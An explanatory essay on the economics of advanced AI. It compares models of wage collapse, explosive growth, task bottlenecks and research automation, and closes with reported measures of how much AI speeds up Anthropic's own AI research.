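Two scenarios assume that human tasks have a maximum complexity, since the brain's computing capacity is finite. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton estimated in 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away, and Korinek and Suh simulated both ends of his range. If full automation takes 20 years, wages grow slightly at first and then collapse before machines can do every task. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. Because these scenarios assume a steady pace of automation, machines can do about 84% of tasks by that point. *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (Korinek, 2023) gives the traditional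 scenario and these two a chance of more than 10% each.

In the last scenario, a burst of automation, AI quickly learns a large share of tasks, for example most cognitive work, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse much as they do in the five-year scenario. The economy keeps building capital until labour is scarce again, and wages recover and grow from about year 9. Such a collapse might last about six years, long enough to ruin many careers.

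### When do growth and wages change together?

After full automation, output in the model grows by 18% a year. This follows from a short formula:

*growth = (A − rate of impatience − depreciation) ÷ aversion to uneven consumption*

*= (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.18*

Growth of 18% is nine times the business-as-usual rate but well below the 30% that many authors call explosive. The growth rate depends heavily on A, the output that each unit of capital produces in a year. Growth of 30% would require A to be 0.74 instead of 0.5. If A were 0.2, growth after full automation would be 3%, but wages would still fall to the return on capital. In this model, full automation always ends labour's scarcity, but it produces explosive growth only if machines are productive enough.

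In the 20-year and five-year scenarios, the wage collapse and the growth take-off come close together because both result from labour no longer being scarce. Each new machine then adds as much output as the last, so investment can continue without diminishing returns. Neither happens under business as usual. In the burst scenario, both happen for a time, as the high return on capital encourages rapid investment while wages are low. But the tail of unautomated tasks shrinks by only 1% a year, so by Korinek and Suh's long-run formula, growth should eventually slow to about 2% again.

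The model also allows rapid growth without a wage collapse, provided some human tasks always remain. With the simulations' parameters, wages grow fastest if machines take over 9% of the remaining human tasks each year. Wages and output then both grow by 18% a year, the same rate as after full automation. At automation rates between 9% and 18%, wages still rise but more slowly. Above 18%, automation outpaces investment and wages collapse. Two economies could therefore have the same growth rate and, in principle, machines with the same abilities, yet wages could be rising rapidly in one and have collapsed in the other because its tasks were automated faster.

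Factories can't run language models, so after an AI breakthrough people keep doing the newly automatable tasks until the economy has built enough computing power. In an extension of the model, wages fall as the new computing power replaces these workers, then rise again once they have all moved to other tasks. A fall in wages during a data-centre boom could therefore be temporary or the start of a permanent collapse.

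### Lower wages or fewer jobs?

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall until employers hire everyone, so a wage collapse leaves everyone employed but at much lower pay. With the simulations' starting values, the wage falls from about 1.4 to 0.5, a loss of 64%. That would reduce a wage of $30 an hour to about $11. Lasting unemployment would result only if that wage were below the legal minimum or below what the worker would accept.

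Korinek also co-wrote the scenarios that Anthropic published in September 2026, which do include unemployment. In the extreme scenario, by the start of 2030 AI performs 30% of the tasks people did in 2024, and it does 90% of that work without a human. Unemployment reaches 11.9%, higher than the American peak after the 2008 financial crisis, and the economy grows by 15.4% a year. The average wage is nonetheless 9.7% higher than it would be without AI, because workers outside the cognitive occupations earn 34% more.

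Unemployment rises in Anthropic's scenario at a much lower level of automation than wages collapse at in Korinek and Suh's model. The two papers count tasks differently, but they can be roughly compared. If machines already do 61% of all tasks and AI then automates 27% of the rest, the automated share rises to about 71%, still well short of 82%. People lose their jobs in Anthropic's scenario because cognitive wages adjust slowly and a software engineer can't easily become an electrician. Other work still exists, and once everyone has adjusted, wages typically end up higher than they would without AI. Anthropic's model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could automate that other work, and it stops in 2030 largely for this reason.

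The same loss of demand for labour can appear as lower pay or as lost jobs, depending on how flexible wages are. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive wages adjust at once, they fall to 42% below their path without AI, and only 2.6% of cognitive workers are unemployed. If they adjust very slowly, with half of the gap remaining after seven years, they end up 2.8% above that path, but unemployment among cognitive workers is 24%. AI has the same abilities in both cases, so capability alone does not determine the unemployment rate.

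Investment makes a similar difference. Anthropic assumes that the capital stock grows by 3% for each 1% rise in what capital earns. If it grew by 1%, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2% lower than without AI instead of 9.7% higher. If investors supplied unlimited capital at the usual return, the average wage would be 30% higher than without AI. These results agree with Korinek and Suh's account of a race, although the newer model works differently and covers only a few years.

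### Jobs reserved for people

Societies may choose to keep some jobs for humans even when machines can do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there are enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages can keep rising even when full automation is technically possible.

The worked example shows roughly how many reserved tasks are "enough". If the law reserved 10% of all tasks for people, the automation share could never exceed 90%, just below the 91% threshold. The wage would be 1.6 instead of 1, still far below the 6.8 that people used to earn. Keeping wages at their peak would require reserving about 18% of tasks. But if the capital stock then doubled to 20, the wage with a 10% reserve would be 12. A small reserve therefore protects wages weakly during a burst of automation and much more strongly later, provided the economy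 keeps investing and the reserve stays in place.

Slowing automation to raise wages reduces output. Korinek and Suh consider a government that wants wages to grow as fast as possible in the 20-year scenario. It lets automation run freely until year 14, when machines can do about 88% of tasks, and then slows it down. Wages then rise exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually loses almost 100% of what it could produce. By the same long-run formula, wages and output would still end up growing by 18% a year, as output does after full automation, so the slowdown lowers the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

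Reserved jobs may not last, either. Korinek and Suh cite earlier work by Korinek and Juelfs, who thought leaving verdicts to human judges might become untenable if AI judges were clearly fairer. Robots might also become so hard to tell apart from human priests that a rule reserving the job for humans would be difficult to enforce. Both arguments require AI well above human level, so reserved jobs might delay the wage collapse rather than prevent it.

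### Fixed resources and unequal skills

Land, minerals and solar energy can limit how much capital is worth building. Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that earns 10% of income to the business-as-usual scenario, in which wages otherwise rise forever. With this change, wages peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. The economy then stops growing.

This is the paper's clearest separation between the wage and growth thresholds, since wages collapse and growth goes to zero. It requires only slow automation and a resource in fixed supply. Korinek and Suh also think that AI will probably speed up research, which would raise wages and growth, but they didn't model the two forces together. They regard chips and chip factories as temporary bottlenecks because firms can build more of them.

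The main model also simplifies by treating all workers as alike. In an extension, each worker has a skill level, the most complex task she can do. When the frontier of automation passes that level, her wage drops to the return on capital, while workers still ahead of the frontier may earn more. Wages therefore do not all collapse on the same date. If skill has no upper limit, a shrinking group of "superstar" workers earns ever higher wages while almost everyone else ends up earning the return on capital.

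Karnofsky's condition, machines that can do everything 10% of people can do, corresponds to the frontier passing the lowest tenth of workers, where "lowest" means those whose work is easiest for machines. An accountant's wage might reach the floor before a gardener's, because accounting takes less computation than pruning a hedge. The extension also assumes that anyone who can do a complex task can do all simpler ones, whereas real workers' abilities are more uneven.

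### Restrepo's alternative

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, reaches a less bleak conclusion about wages. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into any kind of work. Each kind of work requires some amount of computing power, which may be very large. He also assumes that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

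He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to grow without limit, from supplementary work, which does not. Bottleneck work includes producing energy, growing food and advancing science, while supplementary work includes hospitality, crafts and customer support. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people, because automating it would use computing power that is worth more elsewhere.

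The wage of a worker in bottleneck work then depends on how much computing power she saves:

*wage = value of a unit of computing power × units needed to replace the worker*

If replacing a nurse for an hour takes 1,000 units and each unit can produce two cents of output elsewhere, she earns $20 an hour. Workers in jobs that firms haven't automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, since firms would otherwise automate those jobs too. This limit doesn't apply to Korinek and Suh's reserved jobs. If the law bans AI judges, for example, human judges can earn more than it would cost to replace them with AI.

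Restrepo also proves that total wages are at least as high after AGI as before it, if labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. Some workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. In a competitive economy, doing so can't raise total output, so these workers must already produce at least as much outside the zone, and their wages reflect this.

This result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's because the two use different starting points. Restrepo's economy before AGI has no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages after the collapse also equal what people would earn without machines, so they satisfy Restrepo's guarantee exactly. People today earn more than that because they work with a large stock of capital and do tasks that machines can't. Restrepo's guarantee doesn't cover this premium. In his model too, a worker's wage drops when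 machines learn the last task she can do, if computing power is plentiful and algorithms limit automation.

If computing power is the constraint instead, the transition is smooth, and no particular share of automated tasks triggers a wage collapse. Firms automate a task only when they have computing power to spare for it. Total wages rise throughout, although individual workers see temporary falls. AI could be able to do every job in the economy while wages were still rising. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) describe Restrepo's results as predictions about a world with both AGI and abundant computing resources, and that abundance could come much later than AGI.

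Restrepo's figures allow a rough estimate of the delay. He puts the economy's current computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would have thousands to millions of times the capacity of all existing computers. Computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year. Matching all human brains would take 35 to 62 years at that rate, and perhaps 20 to 40 at the faster pace since 2007. AI may need far less computation than a brain to do most jobs, which would shorten the delay considerably.

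Growth depends on the same quantity. Once machines can do all the work, output in Restrepo's basic model is proportional to computing power plus the computing power that people's work is worth. If the number of workers is constant, this means that

*output growth = computing power's share of income × growth of computing power*

If a tenth of income goes to computing power and computing power grows by 29% a year, output grows by about 3% a year. If half of income goes to computing power, output grows by about 15%, and the rate approaches 29% only as labour's share of income approaches zero. In this model, growth therefore becomes near-explosive as labour's share collapses, but wages need not fall.

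## How much automation does explosive growth need?

AI could make the economy grow explosively in two ways. Machines could replace workers throughout production, so that output grows as fast as firms can build machines. Or machines could take over research, so that technology improves ever faster. The two routes need different amounts of automation and affect wages differently.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) argued that AI could restart a feedback loop that drove growth for most of history. New ideas raised output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. World growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, though the older figures are much less reliable. From about 1880, people had fewer children as they got richer, which broke the loop. Output per person in the leading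 economies has since grown steadily at about 2% a year. If AI systems can do what people do, extra output can pay for more AI systems, and the loop works again.

### Replacing workers in production

*Explosive growth from AI automation*, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, estimates how cheap AI workers would have to be for the first route. The calculation assumes AI that can do any job and no improvement in technology at all. Growth passes 30% a year if

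*cost of an AI worker < $150,000 × (savings rate)^(10/7)*

The cost of an AI worker is the cost of the hardware and electricity needed to do one person's work. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate it at $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and a best guess at how much computation a human brain does. At that cost, explosive growth would require the economy to save and invest about 20% of its income, which is normal for a Western country. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they guessed, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. But hardware prices were halving roughly every two and a half years, and at that rate they would fall tenfold in about eight years.

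The estimate leaves out the cost of robots. An industrial welding robot cost about $100,000 in 2015, and if every AI worker needed one, the same formula gives a required savings rate of 83%. Explosive growth by this route therefore probably needs cheap robots as well as cheap AI.

### Bottleneck tasks and the ceiling on output

Tasks that machines cannot do can become bottlenecks, limiting output however cheap everything else becomes. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, connect such tasks with Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of slow-improving sectors to take up a growing share of the economy. For example, farming became much more productive, so food got cheap and farming's share of output shrank. People spent the money they saved on things that were still expensive to produce.

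In one of their examples, as in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year and growth stays steady. Even as the automated share of tasks approaches 100%, workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because their few remaining tasks are essential and expensive.

Korinek and Suh's production function gives the limit exactly. As capital grows without limit, it stops mattering how much more the machines produce, and output approaches

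*ceiling on output = A · L · (1 − s)^(1/(σ−1))*

where A is productivity, L is labour, *s* is the automation share and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −2. If machines can do 90% of tasks, the ceiling is 0.1⁻², or 100 times what the same workers would produce with no automation. The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Ceiling at 90% automation | Ceiling at 99% automation |
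|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 27 | 720 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.7 | 2,200 | 4.6 million |

These multiples overstate the room for growth from here, since today's economy is already partly automated. Korinek and Suh's simulations use an elasticity of 0.5 and start with 61% of tasks automated, which puts output at 4.3 times the unautomated level. From that starting point, unlimited capital would raise output by only another 53% with no further automation. It would allow output to grow 23-fold if 90% of tasks were automated, and about 2,300-fold if 99% were.

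A 23-fold increase would allow the economy to grow by 30% a year for 12 years before hitting the ceiling, with people still doing a tenth of all tasks. Explosive growth can therefore last a decade without full automation, but it can continue indefinitely only if the ceiling keeps rising. At an elasticity of 0.5, machines would have to take over about 12% of the remaining human tasks every year to raise the ceiling by 30% a year. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put the historical rate of takeover for American private business at about 1.7%.

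Erdil and Besiroglu reach the same hundredfold figure for 90% automation, and they think such a jump would probably cause explosive growth unless it took much longer than a decade. They trust this argument less than their others because it assumes practically unlimited machine work on every automated task, but they estimated that the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers.

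### The bottleneck that limits growth also protects wages

As capital grows without limit, workers' share of income approaches 100%, so the wage and output per worker have the same ceiling. At an elasticity of 0.5 and an automation share of 99%, that ceiling is 10,000 times the level without automation. Once machines can do every task, output has no ceiling, but the wage falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

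As long as something essential can't be done without people, they keep their economic value and output can't grow without limit. This is the strongest formal reason to expect mass unemployability and explosive growth at the same capability level. It also implies that a law reserving some tasks for people would cap output as well as protect wages.

Rapid growth and a wage collapse are closely linked only at the end of the automation process. Before that, either can happen without the other, depending on whether investment keeps up with automation, as in the earlier examples from Korinek and Suh's model.

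### Automating research

Technology can improve the tasks people do as well as those machines do, so research offers a way around a fixed ceiling. Korinek and Suh add a research sector to their model in which machines do some tasks and people do the rest. Output and technology then go to infinity in finite time once

*research share ÷ [(1 − production share) × (1 − θ)] > 1*

The two shares are the automation shares in research and in production. The parameter θ measures how existing knowledge affects further discovery, and a low θ means ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the American economy that implies 1 − θ is about 3.1. At that value, research effort has to grow by about 3.1% a year for technology to keep growing by 1% a year.

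Suppose machines do half of research tasks and 85% of production tasks. The condition comes from following one trip around the feedback loop:

1. Technology improves by 1%. Output rises, which pays for more machines, which raise output again. The total increase is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.85), or 6.7%.
2. The economy now has 6.7% more machines for research. Since machines do half of research, and ideas get harder to find, technology improves by 6.7% × 0.5 ÷ 3.1, or about 1.07%.

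Each round of feedback produces a bigger improvement than the last, so growth accelerates without limit. With 80% of production automated, the second improvement would be only 0.8%, and later ones would shrink toward zero.

In this model, explosive growth requires machines to do about 68% of production tasks if they do all of research, and about 97% if they do a tenth of it. Automating research alone is therefore not enough, because faster discovery has to raise output enough to build more machines.

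Growth can thus explode while people still do a substantial part of production. Wages in production go to infinity along with output, so this route reaches the growth threshold without a wage collapse. But workers' share of income is small, because in this version of the model it equals the share of production tasks that people do, which is 15% in the example. Jones and Tonetti put labour's actual share in American private business at 58% in 2023. If it fell to 15%, output per worker would have to nearly quadruple to keep wages from falling.

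The result requires an elasticity of substitution of 1, at which enough capital can make up for any shortage of labour. Korinek and Suh chose this value to make the mathematics tractable, and they also assumed a constant savings rate and machines that never wear out. At any elasticity below 1, with a fixed share of production tasks left to people, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by only 1%, instead of 6.7%. One pass through the loop then produces an improvement of at most 0.32%, even with fully automated research. So growth doesn't explode unless the human share of production tasks keeps shrinking.

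Korinek and Suh also simulated research automation with the bottleneck restored in production and saving chosen optimally. Output still went to infinity shortly after year 10, and wages grew ever faster. The simulation leaves out the fixed resources that stop growth in another version of their model.

### How strong are the bottlenecks?

Much of the disagreement about explosive growth depends on the elasticity of substitution. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 between capital and labour in the United States. Values below about a third would block massive increases in output, but they regard such values as probably outside the plausible range. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which matches the mean estimate in a review of many studies that they cite. They add that estimates between capital and labour are an upper limit for the elasticity between tasks, because they include the effect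 of firms switching tasks from people to machines.

Historical evidence suggests an elasticity below 1. Aghion and colleagues point out that in a simple model with an elasticity of 1, automation raises both growth and capital's share of income. Both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, despite extensive automation. Another possible explanation is that people invented new tasks as fast as machines took over old ones. Computers provide further evidence for an elasticity below 1. Chips have 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of income in American private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it.

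Jones and Tonetti used this evidence to forecast growth. They first estimated how much work machines already do by having ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in several industries and judge how far machines had taken over each one in different years. By this count, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and their results are sensitive to it. At the measured rate of automation, machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's at theirs. If the true rate was half as high, the minimum falls to 0.1 points.

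In the model, machines then take over both production and research. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If AI instead makes machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this second case, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks do, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work.

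The strength of the feedback loop explains the difference between the two forecasts. It is 0.95 in the private business case and about 2.06 in the computer case, where anything above 1 eventually produces an explosion. Below 1, long-run growth is

*loop strength × population growth ÷ (1 − loop strength)*

With population growth of 1%, a strength of 0.95 gives growth of 19% a year, and 0.97 gives 32%. Small errors in measuring past automation could therefore change the eventual outcome completely. They matter much less for this century, because in the private business case the economy takes many decades to get close to its long-run growth rate.

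In the model, automating only one kind of work also has a limited effect on growth. Jones and Tonetti suppose that machines become infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they value at a third of GDP. Output rises by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, by half at 0.5, and to 3.4 times its starting level at 0.75. Such automation would presumably put many office workers out of their jobs, so if the elasticity is low, mass displacement could occur with far less than explosive growth.

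But these figures assume nobody moves into the work that remains. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks in an economy that used to do every task with human labour, and the elasticity is 0.3. If the displaced workers stay idle, output rises 3.6-fold. If they all move into the remaining 5% of tasks, each of those tasks gets 20 times as much labour, and output rises 72-fold.

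*GATE* (2025), which describes Epoch AI's model of AI automation, covers two extremes of how easily workers change tasks. By default, workers move freely into tasks that machines can't do, which makes the bottlenecks relatively weak. *GATE* warns that this may give a relatively aggressive estimate of AI's economic impact. At the other extreme, no one moves and the bottlenecks are as strong as possible. Real economies lie somewhere in between, so slow retraining both raises unemployment and holds back growth, which pushes apart the thresholds for mass labour displacement and explosive growth.

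Other recent models suggest that bottlenecks might disappear quickly enough for growth to explode. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), firms need data to automate tasks, and production generates data. If both data and capital accumulate, output reaches infinity in finite time, because more output provides more data, which lets machines take over more tasks. This can happen even if labour and capital are poor substitutes at any given moment. Growth stays finite if only data or only capital accumulates. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports a similar result from a model of linked research fields, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough.

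### The sceptics' case

The most cautious well-known estimate comes from Acemoglu. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), he calculates that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years, and by less than 0.53% once he allows for tasks that are hard for AI to learn because success is difficult to measure. Jones and Tonetti cite a reply by Aghion and Bunel, who changed some of his assumptions and got 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. Even that is far from explosive growth, but both estimates cover a single decade and are of little use for predicting the effects of AI that can replace most workers, which the explosive growth models assume.

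*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that checking AI's work will be the last bottleneck, and that even if machines do 99% of the work, the 1% that is human oversight would prevent a growth explosion. That 1% would rule out endless explosive growth, but output could still grow a lot before reaching the limit. Suppose that tasks can't substitute for each other at all, which makes the limit as low as possible, and that people's share of tasks falls from 39% (the figure in Korinek and Suh's simulations) to 1%. Each task still done by people would get 39 times as much labour, so output could rise 39-fold, enough for about 14 years of growth at 30%. This would require almost everyone to become good at oversight.

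Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, his term for bottlenecks. He warns that weak links may also make the dangers arrive sooner, because damaging a single link can cause great harm. AI that is superhuman only at software engineering would do little for growth, but someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

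Governments could also slow growth by limiting AI training or requiring human supervision. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, since the potential gains are so large and AI gets cheaper to train over time. They compare such limits to Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got both out from the 1780s until Britain gave up in the 1840s.

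Most experts on long-run growth have not expected explosive growth. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100, though they weren't asked specifically about explosive growth or prompted to consider advanced AI. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was "plausible but far from certain", and that stagnation was plausible too. Erdil and Besiroglu report that he tentatively gave explosive growth a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. They are more confident, giving about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen by 2100.

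### Would GDP show the change?

Official statistics could miss the early part of a growth explosion. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes the "productivity J-curve", an idea from Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson. A new general-purpose technology requires large investments in reorganising work, and statisticians don't count most of these as output. A hospital that spends two years rebuilding its routines around AI diagnosis pays its staff for this work but treats no more patients in the meantime. Its measured productivity falls at first and rises only later.

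GDP also gives little weight to things that have become cheap. If computers earn 3% of income, doubling the amount of computing in a year adds only about 3 percentage points to growth. In the bottleneck models, this measurement is correct, because extra computing is worth little when people are the scarce input. But this weighting means AI could transform one part of the economy while total growth hardly changes.

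Another problem is that GDP statistics don't count what AI systems consume. In the past, a country could double its output by doubling its population, without anyone becoming richer. If the added workers are AI systems, the extra output has to go largely towards making people richer, which could be harder to do quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people's consumption has plenty of room to grow, since giving everyone the living standard of their country's wealthiest residents would raise GDP by orders of magnitude without any new technology.

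Their definition of explosive growth counts only measured output, provided that statisticians measure it at least as well as those in today's leading economies do, including by keeping up with new products. But even perfect statistics might not show where growth is heading. In Jones and Tonetti's private business forecast, the economy follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or never do the last 3%. After that, growth explodes if machines do every task and falls to 0.5% a year if they don't.

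## Could AI automate research before it can replace low-skilled workers?

If growth can explode once machines take over research, whether transformative AI arrives before mass labour displacement depends on how early AI can do science. Karnofsky sees a solid chance that PASTA, AI that could automate science, will arrive before AI that makes low-skilled workers unemployable. PASTA might be unable to lift a fragile box, calm a lost child or help an old man out of bed. Everyone might then still have some skill that employers would pay for, even as rapid scientific progress led to radical new technologies and perhaps human extinction.

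The argument depends on what share of research is done at a desk. Some of it requires handling lab equipment, working with patients or persuading colleagues, and Karnofsky claims only that PASTA might not have to match people at certain kinds of motor control and social interaction.

### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests and board games than to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement, so people use them without noticing how much computation they take. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it.

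Karnofsky suspects that many forecasts ignore this possibility. He finds it odd to expect AI to outcompete low-skilled workers within a few decades but high-skilled ones only decades later. He concedes that this could happen, but worries that people who expect it are anthropomorphising AI by assuming that tasks that are easy for people will also be easy for AI.

One reader of Karnofsky's post suggested that the order might even be the reverse. The reader cited Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 estimates of how likely computers were to take over each occupation, which ranked insurance underwriters as much easier to automate than makeup artists. This seems to support Karnofsky, since underwriting usually requires more formal education. But the reader added that one could also conclude that makeup artists are more skilled. If "skilled" just means "hard to automate", the claim that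 low-skilled work will be automated first is true by definition and no longer a prediction.

Frey and Osborne found that occupations with higher pay and more education were generally safer from automation, partly because they treated creative and social intelligence as obstacles to it. This finding supports the view that AI will replace low-skilled workers before it can automate research. So the examples of the underwriter and the makeup artist show that machines need not automate jobs in order of the skill they require, but not that machines will automate research before care work. The estimates also predate language models.

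The way developers train AI suggests a different order of automation. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* argues that recent leaps are concentrated in tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer and training can reinforce whatever worked. An AI system learning to run a café profitably in this way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Research includes both kinds of task, since a computer can check a proof or score a training run but can't easily score the choice of a research question whose value will take years to become clear. In July 2026, Ord thought that AI systems had not yet shown that they could choose the right experiments or invent new concepts.

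### Erdil and Barnett's opposing case

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it fully takes over research and development (R&D), with a large acceleration in science coming after that.

Their main evidence is the tasks researchers do. They took the 14 tasks that O*NET, a survey of American occupations, lists for medical scientists and judged that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone, including writing articles and grant applications. Only one of the five most important tasks was among these six, and the most important task was following safety procedures when handling toxic materials. They then had GPT-4.5 label the tasks of 12 research occupations and found a similar pattern.

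To do all of a scientist's work, AI would have to use ordinary software, coordinate with people, interpret images and instrument readings, handle equipment and keep a long, complex project on track. An AI with these abilities could also do most other jobs, so Erdil and Barnett expect AI to have displaced many workers by the time it can replace a scientist.

However, the survey describes how people do science, which may not be how it has to be done. A laboratory could have its staff handle the toxic materials and let AI do the rest. Suppose ten scientists each spend half their time at a desk and half at the bench. If AI takes over the desk work, all ten can work at the bench full-time and run twice as many experiments. Running ten times the original number would take 50 people at the bench, unless AI designs experiments that teach more. So science could speed up somewhat without robots, and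 the laboratory would hire more people. Medical science is also a less favourable example for Karnofsky than AI research, because AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers, including the experiments.

Erdil and Barnett also argue that research is worth less than people think. They attribute about 0.2 percentage points of annual American productivity growth between 1988 and 2022 to research paid for by private firms. Adding public research brings this to about 0.4 points, which is half the growth in total factor productivity but only a fifth of the 1.9% annual growth in labour productivity. About half of labour productivity growth came from giving workers more capital, and much of the rest came from things like better management and learning on the job.

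By one estimate, a 1% rise in research spending would raise output by about 0.3%, even if research explained all growth in total factor productivity, while a 1% rise in labour would raise it by 0.6%. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, and much of the benefit of research goes to others rather than the firm that paid for it. AI companies therefore have more to gain from automating ordinary work than research.

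These figures concern the value of research, so they affect which kind of work is automated first only by influencing what companies choose to build and sell. Research could still have a large effect on growth. Erdil and Barnett accept that AI that could do all research, but did nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

AI research might be an exception because it produces better AI, which can do more AI research. Erdil and Barnett think this loop would have a roughly even chance of taking off on a fixed stock of chips if progress depended only on researchers' effort. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. If effort and experiments substitute for each other about as well as labour and capital do in American manufacturing (an elasticity of 0.7), the loop would stop before AI software became ten times as efficient. Erdil and Barnett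 acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research.

### The critics and Barnett's replies

One published response to the essay lists reasons why AI research could be automated early, even compared with other jobs done at a computer. The first AI workers may be scarce and expensive to run, so replacing AI researchers, who earn very high salaries, would pay best. Research also tolerates more failure than a job like surgery, because one brilliant idea can make up for 50 bad ones. AI research is barely regulated, and AI companies understand it better than any other job and own detailed records of how their staff do it. The response adds that governments may care more about chips, weapons and cyber operations than about total output, and would push to automate research in those fields first.

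Erdil and Barnett had argued that better programming tools never caused an explosion in science, but another critic replied that those tools had only just become good when the pair wrote. A third argued that human limits hold research back in ways the statistics can't show. Scientists take decades to train, can keep only a few things in mind at once, and can do only a few hours of hard thinking a day.

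Barnett replied that he and Erdil had claimed only that automating research alone would raise output by much less than automating labour broadly, because progress also depends on the infrastructure, tools and ordinary work needed to run experiments and spread the results. They had not claimed, as some readers assumed, that technological progress matters less than other kinds of growth. This is a good defence of the claim about value, but it doesn't settle which work would be automated first. AI companies could start with their own research because they know how to automate it, even if automating offices would be worth more to everyone else.

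### How much AI research does AI do?

By Anthropic's own measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI R&D in August 2026 (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervise what Claude leads.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. The claim rests on the company's own measurements, and people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

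The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI.

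The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if one includes models from other companies. Most of the benchmark tasks also have clear answers, and Ord says AI learns such tasks fastest. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details would show other companies how to go faster.

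In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model gave a much higher estimate, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

Even if individuals do work 12 times as fast with AI, the company as a whole could work only about twice as fast. This would happen if AI sped up 55% of the company's work 12-fold and left the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, as slow as before.

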